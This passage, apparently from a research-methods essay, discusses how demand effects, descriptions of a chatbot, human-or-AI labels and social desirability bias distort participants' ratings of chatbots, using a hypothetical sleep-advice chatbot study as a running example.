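Differences in setting probably explain part of the disagreement. Coles and colleagues mostly drew on studies of students who took part in person, and they found smaller effects online. An experimenter in the room can give people cues through tone and expression, and can make them want to help. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 experiment in which participants who had seen words related to old age walked more slowly or more quickly depending on which result the experimenter expected. Online participants have no experimenter in the room, but they can still respond to expectations that reach them through the program, as Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*.

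*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) compared students from a university's laboratory pool with workers on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All three groups took part online, so the comparison can't settle how much personal contact with researchers matters. Participants read a sentence in red saying that they would do the researchers "a favor" by choosing a higher or lower number than they normally would. In one task, 236 students stated how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of winning $10. Students who had been asked to go higher offered an average of $6.11, less than the average of $6.33 across all groups.

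Money may explain some of this restraint, since overpaying for a lottery ticket to please a researcher costs participants money, while adding a point to a trust rating doesn't. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Mummolo and Peterson mostly asked for opinions, and the participants who rated political warmth had no money at stake either.

Mummolo and Peterson also tested whether participants were unable to help confirm the hypothesis or just didn't want to, by offering some of them a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported it. On Mechanical Turk, the bonus widened the gap in the nuclear weapons experiment by 14 percentage points, so these workers could comply but hadn't bothered to without pay. In the samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the bonus had no detectable effect. Many of those participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis from a list after reading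 it, which suggests they weren't paying much attention.

Participants who want to confirm the hypothesis can probably do so more easily in chatbot studies than in political surveys. To help Mummolo and Peterson, a participant had to separate the experiment from the rest of the survey, work out what other people were reading and decide which answer would widen the difference between groups. A participant who has just read several sympathetic sentences and sees the statement "I trusted the chatbot" can easily tell which end of the scale would please someone enthusiastic about empathetic chatbots. Unwillingness to help may well protect both kinds of study equally. These comparisons are extrapolations, since neither Mummolo and Peterson nor Woodley and colleagues used a chatbot.

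The null results are also limited because telling people the hypothesis doesn't mean that they take it in. In the three Prolific experiments, the hint towards higher answers raised the share of people who named the matching hypothesis by 24 to 43 percentage points, or about 32 on average. If only those people changed their answers, an average effect of 0.13, the top of the credible interval that Woodley and colleagues report, would mean a change of about 0.4 in each of them. A minority could therefore still have complied strongly. This would matter in a chatbot study if one version led many more people to guess the purpose than the other.

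Orne suspected that an obvious cue may have less effect than a subtle one, because people who become fully aware of what the researcher wants try especially hard to be honest. If he was right, an experiment that announces its hypothesis is a poor test of how people respond to a hypothesis they have half guessed. The evidence is weakly against him. Mummolo and Peterson also tried giving participants a hint, which had no effect on the results, although it made only about 5% or 6% more people guess correctly. The participants who worked out the hypothesis for themselves are a more relevant test, and the estimate for them was slightly positive and very uncertain.

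In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the newer evidence, the economists De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects are likely to have a limited impact and that good study design can normally deal with them. For an online study in which each participant uses only one version of a chatbot, it seems reasonable to expect a demand effect of 0 to 0.2. It would be rash to expect the same in a laboratory study where the chatbot's developer greets participants in person.

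A small demand effect can produce a significant result when there is no real effect, and a larger sample makes this more likely because it reduces random error but not bias. When Winichakul and colleagues pushed two groups to respond in opposite directions, they could not erase or reverse any of the well-known effects they tested. They could create an apparent effect where none existed, but only in the larger online samples. A chatbot study with 770 people per version would report a significant difference about half the time if the only difference between the groups was a demand effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

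### Faking a connection and feeling one

The experiments above measure whether participants' answers change, while Corneille and Lush examine the psychological process behind those answers. In their framework, participants may be right about the hypothesis, wrong about it or have no idea of it, and they may want to comply or resist. Participants can then produce the expected answer in different ways.

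Faking means reporting something that did not happen, as when a participant feels nothing towards the chatbot but marks 6 for "I felt a connection with the chatbot". Someone who is imagining creates the feeling on purpose, like a reader who becomes absorbed in a novel and grieves for a character. Corneille and Lush call the third possibility phenomenological control. People again create a real experience that fits what they expect, but they don't realise they are doing it, so the experience seems to come from outside. This is best known from hypnosis, but it doesn't require a hypnotist. In one study that Corneille and Lush cite, participants had to say whether samples of distilled water contained salt. About 30% later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt.

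Ratings of felt connection mean different things, and call for different remedies, depending on whether participants fake the feeling or really have it. A promise of anonymity might discourage faking, but it would not change the rating of someone who expected to feel close to the chatbot and then did. Physiological measures aren't a complete solution either, since a person who really has the feeling may also show its physical signs.

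Whether such a rating is biased depends on the claim it is used to support. It is accurate as evidence that participants felt connected, but misleading as evidence that the chatbot's sympathetic wording caused the connection, because a neutral chatbot and a strong enough suggestion might have produced the same feeling. It also matters whether people have the same expectation outside the study. People who download an app advertised as a caring companion have similar expectations, so their feelings of closeness could arise in the same way and be just as real. People who meet an empathetic chatbot on their bank's website probably don't, so a result that depended on the expectation might not apply to them.

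Researchers dispute how often phenomenological control explains ordinary research findings. Much of the argument concerns the rubber hand illusion, in which people see a fake hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand and come to feel that the fake hand is their own. Lush and colleagues attribute much of the reported feeling to expectation. Judging by its title, *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* defends the older explanation, that the feeling comes from the match between sight and touch. A researcher could look for the same process with chatbots by measuring how readily participants respond to imaginative suggestions and checking whether the empathetic version's advantage in felt connection is concentrated among the most responsive. This would need a large sample, and the most responsive participants might differ in other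 ways, such as being more easily moved by kind words from anyone.

### One chatbot version per person or both

Whether each participant sees one chatbot or both affects what they can guess more than any cover story does. Participants who use only the neutral version can't know that an empathetic one exists, but those who use both and answer the same questions about warmth after each will almost certainly guess that the study is comparing warmth. Orne remarked that even the dullest student expects a change when a test is given twice with something in between. Studies that ask for new ratings after every few messages have the same problem.

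A study needs fewer participants when each person rates both versions of the chatbot, because comparing a person's two ratings removes the differences between generous and strict raters. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, a study needs about 50 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.40, compared with about 200 if each person rates only one version. The number of conversations falls only by half, from about 200 to 100, because each person has two.

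There is little direct evidence about how much bias is added when each person rates several versions of a product. Coles and colleagues compared designs that differed in how researchers assigned the demand cue, not in how many versions each person saw. One of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments is more relevant. Participants chose between two news items shown side by side, each labelled with its source, so they could see the difference being studied. Telling them that the researchers expected people to prefer a politically friendly source did not strengthen that preference, and in one sample it slightly weakened it. This is mildly reassuring, although the contrast between the sources might already have revealed the hypothesis to participants who weren't told it.

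Having each participant use only one version of the chatbot doesn't remove the problem, because participants can still notice the empathy. If a questionnaire asks both groups about warmth, users of the empathetic chatbot can connect the questions with something they noticed, which makes the hypothesis easier to guess. Users of the neutral one may think the study is about sleep advice. Any resulting bias would therefore affect the two groups differently. Researchers can check how uneven the guessing is by running a small pilot and asking people from each group what they think the study is about.

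A sensible compromise is to recruit the 200 people anyway and give everyone both versions in random order, with the first rating as the main result. Participants know from the start that the session has two parts, but not that the second part is another chatbot. The first ratings form an ordinary one-version study, and the second conversation adds information with modest extra effort. Suppose the first ratings differ by 0.5 points, but across both conversations the average person rates the empathetic version 0.9 points above the neutral one. The extra 0.4 points come from having seen both. Some of that may be compliance, and some may be fair comparison, since people often notice that a reply was cold only after seeing a warmer one. Either way, the 0.5-point difference is the better guide to how users will react to a chatbot they meet on its own.

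### Which precautions are worth their cost

Some precautions take little effort and don't require lying to participants, so they are worthwhile even if demand effects are usually small. In the recruitment notice, researchers can invite people to "try a chatbot that gives advice about sleep" without mentioning empathy. They can ask about trust before warmth, and mix a few questions about speed or clarity in with the trust questions. They can also stay out of the room, or at least not know which version a participant is using.

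False cover stories are harder to justify. Mummolo and Peterson argue that much of the effort researchers spend disguising hypotheses, including through deception, may be unnecessary. Deception also does lasting harm, because participants learn to distrust researchers. One of Orne's participants told him, "Psychologists always lie!" A participant who rejects the official story will look for another and may settle on something worse than the truth.

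Asking participants about the hypothesis at the end of a study is useful but limited. Klein and colleagues examined 346 experiments from two leading psychology journals and found that most reports mentioned no check on what participants knew or suspected, even when the experiment involved deception. Orne recommended starting with a broad question about what the experiment was for, and encouraging people who say they don't know to guess. Detailed questioning can create the awareness it is supposed to detect. Corneille and Lush recount a dispute from 1969 in which Monte Page used 17 questions and found that only people who knew the purpose of a study showed its effect. Arthur Staats, whose research Page was criticising, replied that asking so many questions practically required people to claim they had seen through the study.

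A short rating scale avoids some of this. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* describes one with four statements about how well participants think they understood what the researchers were testing. Researchers take an average below 4 on the 7-point scale to mean that demand characteristics don't explain their findings. But a sample with an average of 3.5 could include a sizeable minority who knew exactly what was being tested. The scale also records how confident participants are, even if they are wrong about the hypothesis.

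Removing everyone who guessed the hypothesis is usually a mistake. Suppose 40 of the 100 people who used the empathetic chatbot guess it, compared with 10 of the 100 who used the neutral one. Those who guessed probably noticed the empathetic chatbot's kind sentences, and some of them will have trusted it more as a result. Removing them leaves mostly people on whom the empathy made little impression, so the gap in trust between the two groups would shrink even if nobody had tried to please the researcher. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis and report how many people in each group guessed correctly.

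Orne's own remedy deserves more use. The researcher describes the study to people who won't take part, shows them the chatbot's script and the questionnaire, and asks how they would answer. For the sleep study, 50 people could read the empathetic script and 50 the neutral one, which would take a few minutes each. If their predicted trust ratings differ by about 0.5 points, expectation alone could have produced the real result. Orne cautioned that this isn't proof, since people may correctly predict a real effect. A predicted gap near zero would be more informative, because participants can't easily conform to an expectation that people like them don't have. To measure how much expectations can change participants' ratings, a researcher can tell a random subset what to expect and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

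## What participants are told about the system beforehand

Participants can have expectations about a chatbot without knowing the study's hypothesis. If the sleep study's welcome page promised "a caring companion for bad nights", people would start the conversation looking for kindness, even if they never suspected that the researcher was comparing two levels of empathy. Someone else might guess the hypothesis exactly and expect the chatbot to be useless. These expectations are different from demand effects, which depend on what participants think the researcher wants. Hiding the hypothesis doesn't remove the expectations, which affect both how people talk to the chatbot and how they answer the questionnaire.

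### One chatbot with three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to chat with a mental health companion and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the companion had no motives, another that it cared about users' wellbeing, and another that it would try to deceive them. About half of each group used a companion built on GPT-3, a generative language model. The others used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

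GPT-3 users rated trustworthiness at an average of 5.13 out of 7 with the caring description, 4.59 with the no-motives description and 3.81 with the manipulative one. Their average empathy ratings were 5.24, 4.15 and 3.88. The means and standard deviations that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report give a d of about 0.32 for trust and 0.61 for empathy between the caring and no-motives descriptions. A short introduction changed trust almost as much as the whole empathetic script did in the invented sleep study. The empathy result is less impressive because the empathy item echoes the description.

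According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants who read that the AI was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative.

The descriptions made almost no difference to trust in ELIZA, which averaged between 1.83 and 2.02 in all three groups. Its users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. Ratings were too low for the manipulative description to reduce them much, but the caring description could have raised them considerably. Rated empathy was about half a point higher with the caring description than with the no-motives one, which could be chance, and trust was no higher. If participants had just marked whatever the introduction suggested, trust in ELIZA should have risen too, so compliance alone probably doesn't explain the GPT-3 results.

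### How expectations change the conversation

A generative chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. A user who expects care might begin with "I lie awake worrying about my mother", and a suspicious user with "what can you do". The same model will probably answer the first with sympathy and the second with a list of functions. Each reply influences the user's next message, so after ten messages the two users have had quite different conversations. Their trust ratings could differ even if both rated it honestly. ELIZA mostly turns the user's words into stock questions, so the user's beliefs have less effect on its replies.

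Pataranutaporn said in Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* that people who think the AI is caring become more positive, which makes the AI more positive in turn. The evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the evidence on ratings. The researchers used software to score how positive each message was, then grouped conversations by the motive participants perceived, not by the description they had received. Someone who got a few curt replies might have decided the agent was manipulative, in which case the conversation shaped the belief.

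The data also support the negative half of the loop better than the positive half. Among GPT-3 users who perceived manipulation, both their messages and the agent's became more negative over time. Among those who perceived care, the agent's messages became slightly more positive on one of two measures, but the users' messages showed no clear trend.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, provide better evidence that beliefs change how users write. In one study, 334 students took turns with a partner answering personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's answers, which the researchers had prepared in advance, came from a human or a language model. Students who believed that their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less. Their shorter answers could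 not affect the prepared replies, but would have given a live chatbot less to respond to.

### When a description overstates the system

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied a model's real and advertised ability separately. Each of the 162 participants saw a landing page with a model name and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then used one of six language models to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms. The page was accurate for a third of participants, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest.

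Before using the model, people who had seen a page that overstated it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen a page that understated it (d = 0.66). The difference was smaller for a combined score of usefulness and ease of use (d = 0.43). Both differences shrank with use but did not disappear.

The paper's procedure section puts the initial questionnaires before the landing page, but its analysis treats them as coming afterwards. If the questionnaires came first, the page couldn't have influenced the answers, and the gap in intelligence ratings would have to be due to chance. With random assignment, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand studies, so the mistake is probably in the procedure section.

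On the acronym task, participants whose page overstated the model sent more and shorter messages, often plain orders such as "try again". Those whose page understated it more often built on the model's suggestions. However, nobody in the overstated group used the best models, because a page can't overstate them, and two thirds used the weakest. Some of the group's impatience may have been a reaction to poor answers.

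The description had no detectable effect on GPT-5's scores of the finished work, though better models produced higher-scoring work. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the description. The reported figures imply that overstated pages raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with understated ones, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8.

Morabito and colleagues also tested what predicted the change in each person's ratings from before to after use. They report standardised coefficients, which give the change in standard deviations that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor:

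| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence about working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the two coefficients for quality could easily be due to chance. Morabito and colleagues conclude that ratings measure the management of expectations at least as much as they measure the model. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Saying that a model exceeded your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it rose, so a strong link between the two answers isn't surprising, and a good mood would raise both. GPT-5's quality scores also correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, so random error in them has probably shrunk the coefficients for quality.

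The 2023 study *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* found that people who did better in a task tended to rate the agent they had worked with as more benevolent, all else being equal. Success can therefore affect ratings without making them more accurate. A user who happened to sleep well after talking to a chatbot might similarly credit it with good intentions.

### Imaginary AI help and human-or-AI labels

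In placebo studies, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was helping them solve word puzzles expected to do better, and afterwards still believed they had done better. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* that even negative descriptions of an imaginary AI did not lower expectations. A cautious introduction may therefore not cancel out what people already believe about AI.

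High expectations don't always carry over into ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better with a computer mouse that supposedly had AI support, but neither their performance nor their later ratings improved. The paper suggests this may be because people already know how a mouse should feel. Most people have much less experience judging whether to trust a chatbot, so a description could influence that judgment more.

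Other experiments keep the text the same and change only its supposed author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human author. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* gives the effect in one of these studies as d = 0.34. Participants who suspected on their own that an AI had helped the supposed human also gave lower ratings. In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, students felt closer to a partner they believed was human (an average of 4.17 on a nine-step scale) than to one they believed was an AI (3.72).

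Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, are more sceptical about label effects. Their participants rated relationship advice that people or GPT-4 had written for someone else. The labels had no significant effect in the first experiment (n = 641). In the second (n = 500), which repeated the label on every page, the human label raised ratings of quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy but not of the other two kinds of empathy. The real author affected quality ratings more than the label did, with AI-written advice rated higher in both experiments (d = 0.41 and d = 0.53). People may care less about who wrote a reply when the problem isn't their own.

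The first experiment is also harder to interpret because Festor and colleagues removed 288 of the 931 participants for misremembering their instructions. That left 268 people in the AI-label group and 155 in the group without a label. The exclusions probably affected one group more than another, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic AI, meaning one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Among 2,610 people, a plain statement that the system was an AI changed none of the ratings, but a warning about sycophancy slightly lowered trust.

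In the table, a positive d means the description named first produced the higher rating. The figures for Pataranutaporn and colleagues and for Kleinert and colleagues were calculated from their reported means and standard deviations.

| Study | Descriptions compared | Rating | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, GPT-3 | Caring and no motives | Trust | 0.32 |
| Morabito and colleagues | Overstated and understated ability | Intelligence, before use | 0.66 |
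| Rubin and colleagues, Study 1a | Human and AI author | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Human and AI partner | Closeness | 0.25 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Human and AI author | Quality of advice | 0.26 |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | No label and sycophancy warning | Moral trust | 0.18 |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | No label and plain AI disclosure | All ratings | Below 0.08 either way |

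Several of these effects are larger than the 0 to 0.2 that seems reasonable for demand effects in an online study. If the empathetic and neutral chatbots in the sleep study were introduced differently, the introductions alone could account for most of the effect (d = 0.40).

If both systems are introduced the same way, much of the introduction's effect should cancel out when their ratings are compared. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared replies from a chatbot and from physicians, and readers' beliefs about the author shifted empathy ratings by about the same amount for both. Kleinert and colleagues and Festor and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect of a label depended on the real author. A description can affect ratings of two systems differently, as it did with GPT-3 and ELIZA, but those two differed much more in quality than two versions of one sleep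 chatbot would.

### Biased answers or different conversations

Suppose that telling participants a chatbot is caring raises its trust rating by half a point. They may have had the same experience as participants who weren't told this, but reported it more favourably. They may have interpreted the same replies more charitably, or written messages that drew warmer replies. The ratings would misreport participants' experience only in the first case, but a researcher couldn't attribute the increase to the chatbot's wording in any of the three.

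When experiments use prepared replies, warmer replies can't explain the label effects. The effects in Rubin and colleagues' studies must therefore come from how people read or reported the same text. Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote less to a supposed AI, which suggests that the label affected more than their questionnaire answers. Students who wrote more also felt closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26), although closeness could have made them write more.

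The sycophancy warnings seem to have worked differently. They lowered trust but not the feeling of being understood, validated and cared for. Participants may have had much the same experience of the conversation but drawn more cautious conclusions from it.

When participants receive one of two descriptions of a generative chatbot and then chat with it freely, the researcher needs the transcripts to tell whether a difference in the conversations explains a difference in the users' ratings. People who don't know which description each user received can rate the warmth of the chatbot's replies. If they rate the replies to both groups about equally, a difference in the conversations probably doesn't explain the users' ratings. Comparing message lengths takes less work, but it misses changes in tone.

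A further experiment can separate the effects of the text and the description. New readers each rate a transcript from one of the two groups, and the researcher randomly tells them either that the chatbot is caring or nothing about it. If transcripts from the caring group score 0.3 points higher regardless of what readers were told, the conversations differed. If the same transcripts score 0.2 points higher when readers are told the chatbot is caring, the description also changes how people read the transcripts or report their impressions. These amounts won't transfer exactly to the original users, who were talking about their own sleep.

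Comparing only users whose conversations looked alike undoes the random assignment. A user who expected manipulation and still had a warm conversation is probably more trusting than most, so the matched groups would differ in temperament.

### Introducing the chatbot

A neutral introduction describes what the program does, for example "You will chat with a computer program that gives advice about sleep." It leaves out words such as "caring" and "advanced", and it doesn't name a well-known model. It should still say that the chatbot is a program. Otherwise participants will guess, and more of them may suspect that a person is typing if the chatbot is empathetic. The 2026 warning-label study suggests that this disclosure has little effect on ratings.

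Both groups should see the same consent form, chatbot name, picture and opening screen. But shared wording can still bias the comparison if it suits one version better. If everyone reads that they will meet a caring companion, users of the neutral chatbot may be disappointed and rate it lower, which would widen the gap in trust. Participants also bring their own beliefs. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, some users found a stress chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying, while others found it kind. Users who were annoyed would have less to object to in a neutral chatbot.

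If the chatbot will eventually have a marketing page, the researcher can show that page to a random half of each group and the plain introduction to the other half. This tests whether the empathetic version's advantage depends on the marketing. However, detecting a change as large as the advantage itself takes about four times as many participants as detecting the advantage, or roughly 800 instead of 200 for the sleep study.

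Researchers can measure expectations by asking participants, after the introduction and before the chat, to rate how useful, clear and friendly they expect the program to be. If both groups have read the same introduction, these ratings can't depend on which chatbot a participant is about to use, so researchers can safely adjust the final trust ratings for them. If expectations and final trust correlate at 0.5, the adjustment reduces the number of participants needed by about a quarter, for example from 200 to 150.

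Adjusting final ratings for initial ones is unsafe when participants get different introductions to the chatbot, because it removes part of the effect of those introductions. Kleinert and colleagues avoided subtracting initial closeness from final closeness partly for this reason. Asking about friendliness in advance can also hint at the study's purpose or make people repeat their first answer. To check for this, researchers can ask a random half of the participants in advance and compare the two halves' final ratings.

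## Answers people are reluctant to give

Some participants know the honest answer but would rather not give it, and a neutral introduction does little to change that. Someone who felt looked after by the sleep chatbot may mark 2 for "I felt attached to the chatbot" because marking 6 would be a bit embarrassing. This is social desirability bias, and it can affect people who have no idea what the researcher hopes to find.

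### Why people misreport

Psychologists first treated the bias as a stable trait that some people have more of than others. Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published the best-known scale for it in 1960. Such scales ask about minor failings that nearly everyone has. The German SES-17, for example, includes the item "I occasionally speak badly of others behind their back". People may truthfully deny one of these failings, but those who deny all of them are probably describing themselves too favorably.

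In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished impression management, which is deliberate and aimed at an audience, from self-deception, in which people believe their own flattering answers. He found that people scored higher on impression management when they answered without privacy, as Kang and Morie (2013) note. Someone who knows he has grown fond of a chatbot but gives a low rating for attachment is managing an impression. If he has instead convinced himself that the chatbot is only a tool, he will give the same low rating however private the form is.

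*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) also lists fear of material consequences as a reason people are reluctant to answer truthfully. A student who had a chatbot write an essay might worry about being punished for admitting it, even in a survey that doesn't ask for names. The worry has some basis, since postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

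In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely situational. The amount depends on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report.

The best evidence that people shade their answers comes from comparing those answers with records. In a study of Ugandan firms that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 85% of the firms that evaded tax denied it. Across the behaviours they reviewed, people often denied disreputable things they had done but seldom confessed to things they hadn't. Careless answering would produce many errors of both kinds. There are no records of who felt attached to a chatbot, so nobody can check those answers this way.

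### Answering without a human interviewer

People admit more when they fill in a form themselves than when they answer an interviewer. After Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview and compared their answers with the electoral register. Overreporting of voting was 4.2% by phone and about a third lower on the web, at 2.8%. Underreporting was 0.3% in both.

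In an experiment with more than 300 adults in Illinois, more people admitted using illegal drugs when they filled in the questionnaire themselves rather than answer an interviewer. The gap between the numbers of sexual partners that men and women reported also narrowed. The narrower gap is more convincing evidence that answers became more accurate, because the totals for men and women should roughly match, whereas some of the additional drug admissions could be false.

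People disclose only slightly more on a computer than on a paper form. Weisband and Kiesler's *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (1996) combined 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more when a computer asked the questions, but some of those studies compared the computer with a human interviewer. Richman and colleagues' 1999 meta-analysis found only a small difference between computer and paper. The difference depended on the year of publication, perhaps because questionnaires on screen came to look more like those on paper. A later set of meta-analyses, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, put the overall effect at 0.01.

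These reviews mostly covered personality and mental health scales, where few answers could get anyone into trouble. Turner, Ku and colleagues, in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, asked 1,690 young men about riskier subjects, and the men reported more when a computer read the questions aloud than when they answered on paper. A question about attachment to a chatbot is probably closer to a personality question than to one about injecting drugs, so researchers can expect little change from replacing paper with a screen. Removing a research assistant who sits beside the participant and asks how the conversation went would probably change the answers more.

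### Automated interviewers

A program that asks questions in conversation may feel more like another person than a questionnaire does. Lucas and colleagues (2014) varied whether people believed that a human was observing their interview with a computer character and, separately, whether one actually was. People were more open when they believed no one was observing, whether or not that was true. Today's chatbot users may know that an interviewer is automated and still suspect that someone will read the transcript, so calling the interviewer "an AI" may reassure them less than it would have in 2014.

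Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview with a recorded voice. Half believed the voice belonged to a person and half believed a program had generated it. Students who believed the interviewer was a person smiled during about 13% of the questions and filled silences during 47%, compared with 8% and 28% for the other group. People apparently try less hard to impress a machine. The two groups' ratings of the interviewer didn't differ, though with 20 students per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

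If people are more candid with a machine than with a person, they might be less candid with a more humanlike machine, but there is little evidence for this. Kang and Morie asked 294 people about lying and similar lapses, using either plain text or an animated character, and found no overall difference in how much people flattered themselves. When the character first confessed to lapses of its own, people who worried about their public image gave more candid answers than those who didn't. But Kang and Morie looked for this pattern in four conditions, and a result that strong would appear in at least one by chance about 9% of the time. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger added pictures or voices to automated surveys in three studies, each with more than 1,000 people, and found only one effect, which was very small.

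Research on interviewers built from large language models has mostly measured outcomes other than candour. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), 1,800 people took a web survey in which chatbots asked follow-up questions and proposed categories for the answers. The answers became more detailed, but more detailed answers aren't necessarily more candid, and the study didn't measure whether people admitted anything embarrassing. Respondents also tended to accept the chatbot's category when it was wrong. An interviewer that asks "It sounds as if you became attached to the chatbot, is that right?" could therefore produce false admissions through acquiescence, while embarrassment keeps other people from making true ones. An open question, such as "How did you feel about the chatbot by the end?", at least doesn't suggest an answer for people to agree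 with.

Barari and colleagues describe an earlier study in which monitors sat in on interviews of students by humans and by an AI. Because the students always had a human audience, it was hard to tell whether the AI reduced social desirability bias.

### What is embarrassing to say about a chatbot

The clearest evidence of embarrassment is about whether people use AI at all. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) surveyed 338 university students, who reported much more use by their peers than by themselves. KQED reports that the gap was 30 percentage points and that Kale attributes it to shame, because students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work.

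The gap doesn't measure under-reporting directly. If students reported their own use honestly but overestimated their peers' use by 30 points, the survey would show the same gap. Overestimation is quite likely, since a classmate using a chatbot is easier to notice than one working without it. Under-reporting could be anywhere from zero to 30 points, or more if students underestimate their peers' use.

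Embarrassment also depends on the setting. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that employees might over-report their AI use because most employers now want them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters. So the same person could play down AI use in a university survey and exaggerate it in a workplace survey.

Answers about dependence are harder to interpret. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on published dependence scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible.

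Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales, which draw on ideas about addiction, miss what young adults mean by dependence, such as frequent use and handing over decisions. Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because these people had said on the same form that they were dependent. It could still be part of the explanation if relying on a chatbot for coursework is easier to admit than needing one emotionally. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so most of the denials were probably honest.

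The survey was anonymous, used neutral wording where possible, and covered both good and bad behaviours that go with dependence. It also included the example that people depend on glasses to see. These were sensible choices, but the glasses comparison might have made dependence sound so harmless that more people accepted the label. Another item, "I hide the extent of my AI chatbot usage from family, friends, or therapists", had a median of 1 in both groups, but people who hide their use from their families may not reveal it in a survey either.

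Ratings of a particular chatbot are likely to be biased in the following directions. The directions are guesses based on these findings, and politeness towards the chatbot could bias some answers the opposite way.

| Item | Answer that probably looks better now | Expected error | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt attached to the chatbot" | Disagree | Too low | Attachment becomes ordinary, and the error shrinks |
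| "The chatbot is a friend" | Disagree | Too low, probably by more | Among companion-app enthusiasts, agreeing may already look better |
| "I depend on chatbots" | Disagree, especially about emotional support | Too low | Employers reward heavy use, and work-related answers become too high |
| "I trusted the chatbot" | Moderate or cautious agreement | Slightly too low | Distrust starts to look ignorant, and answers become too high |
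| "I checked the chatbot's advice" | Agree | Too high | Checking starts to seem unnecessary, and the error shrinks |

Norms differ between groups and change over time, so a change in ratings may reflect a change in what people will admit. If the average attachment rating rises from 2.5 to 3.5 over five years, users may have grown closer to their chatbots or just become less ashamed of their attachment. At the end of a study, researchers can ask participants which answer most people would approve of. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest making this an open question. The responses would also show whether the empathetic and neutral groups see different answers as respectable.

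The bias can differ between the groups even if they share the same norms, because only people who feel attached to a chatbot can deny it. Suppose 30 of 100 people who used the empathetic sleep chatbot feel attached to it, compared with 10 of 100 who used the neutral one. If a third of the attached people in each group deny it, only 20 people in the first group and about 7 in the second will report attachment. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 13, so the study understates the effect of empathy. Cautious answers about trust are more likely to cancel out when the groups are compared, since users of either chatbot can lower their rating by a point to avoid seeming gullible.

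### Anonymity and gentler wording

A promise of anonymity works only if participants believe it, and a long one can make a harmless question seem risky to answer. One plain sentence is probably enough, as long as the researcher doesn't also ask for identifying details such as a date of birth and postcode. Anonymity is harder to promise in chatbot studies because participants know that the researcher can read the conversation. Someone who told the chatbot about a divorce may not feel anonymous when rating it. Storing ratings without a link to the transcripts would help, but the researcher then couldn't check how the conversation influenced the rating.

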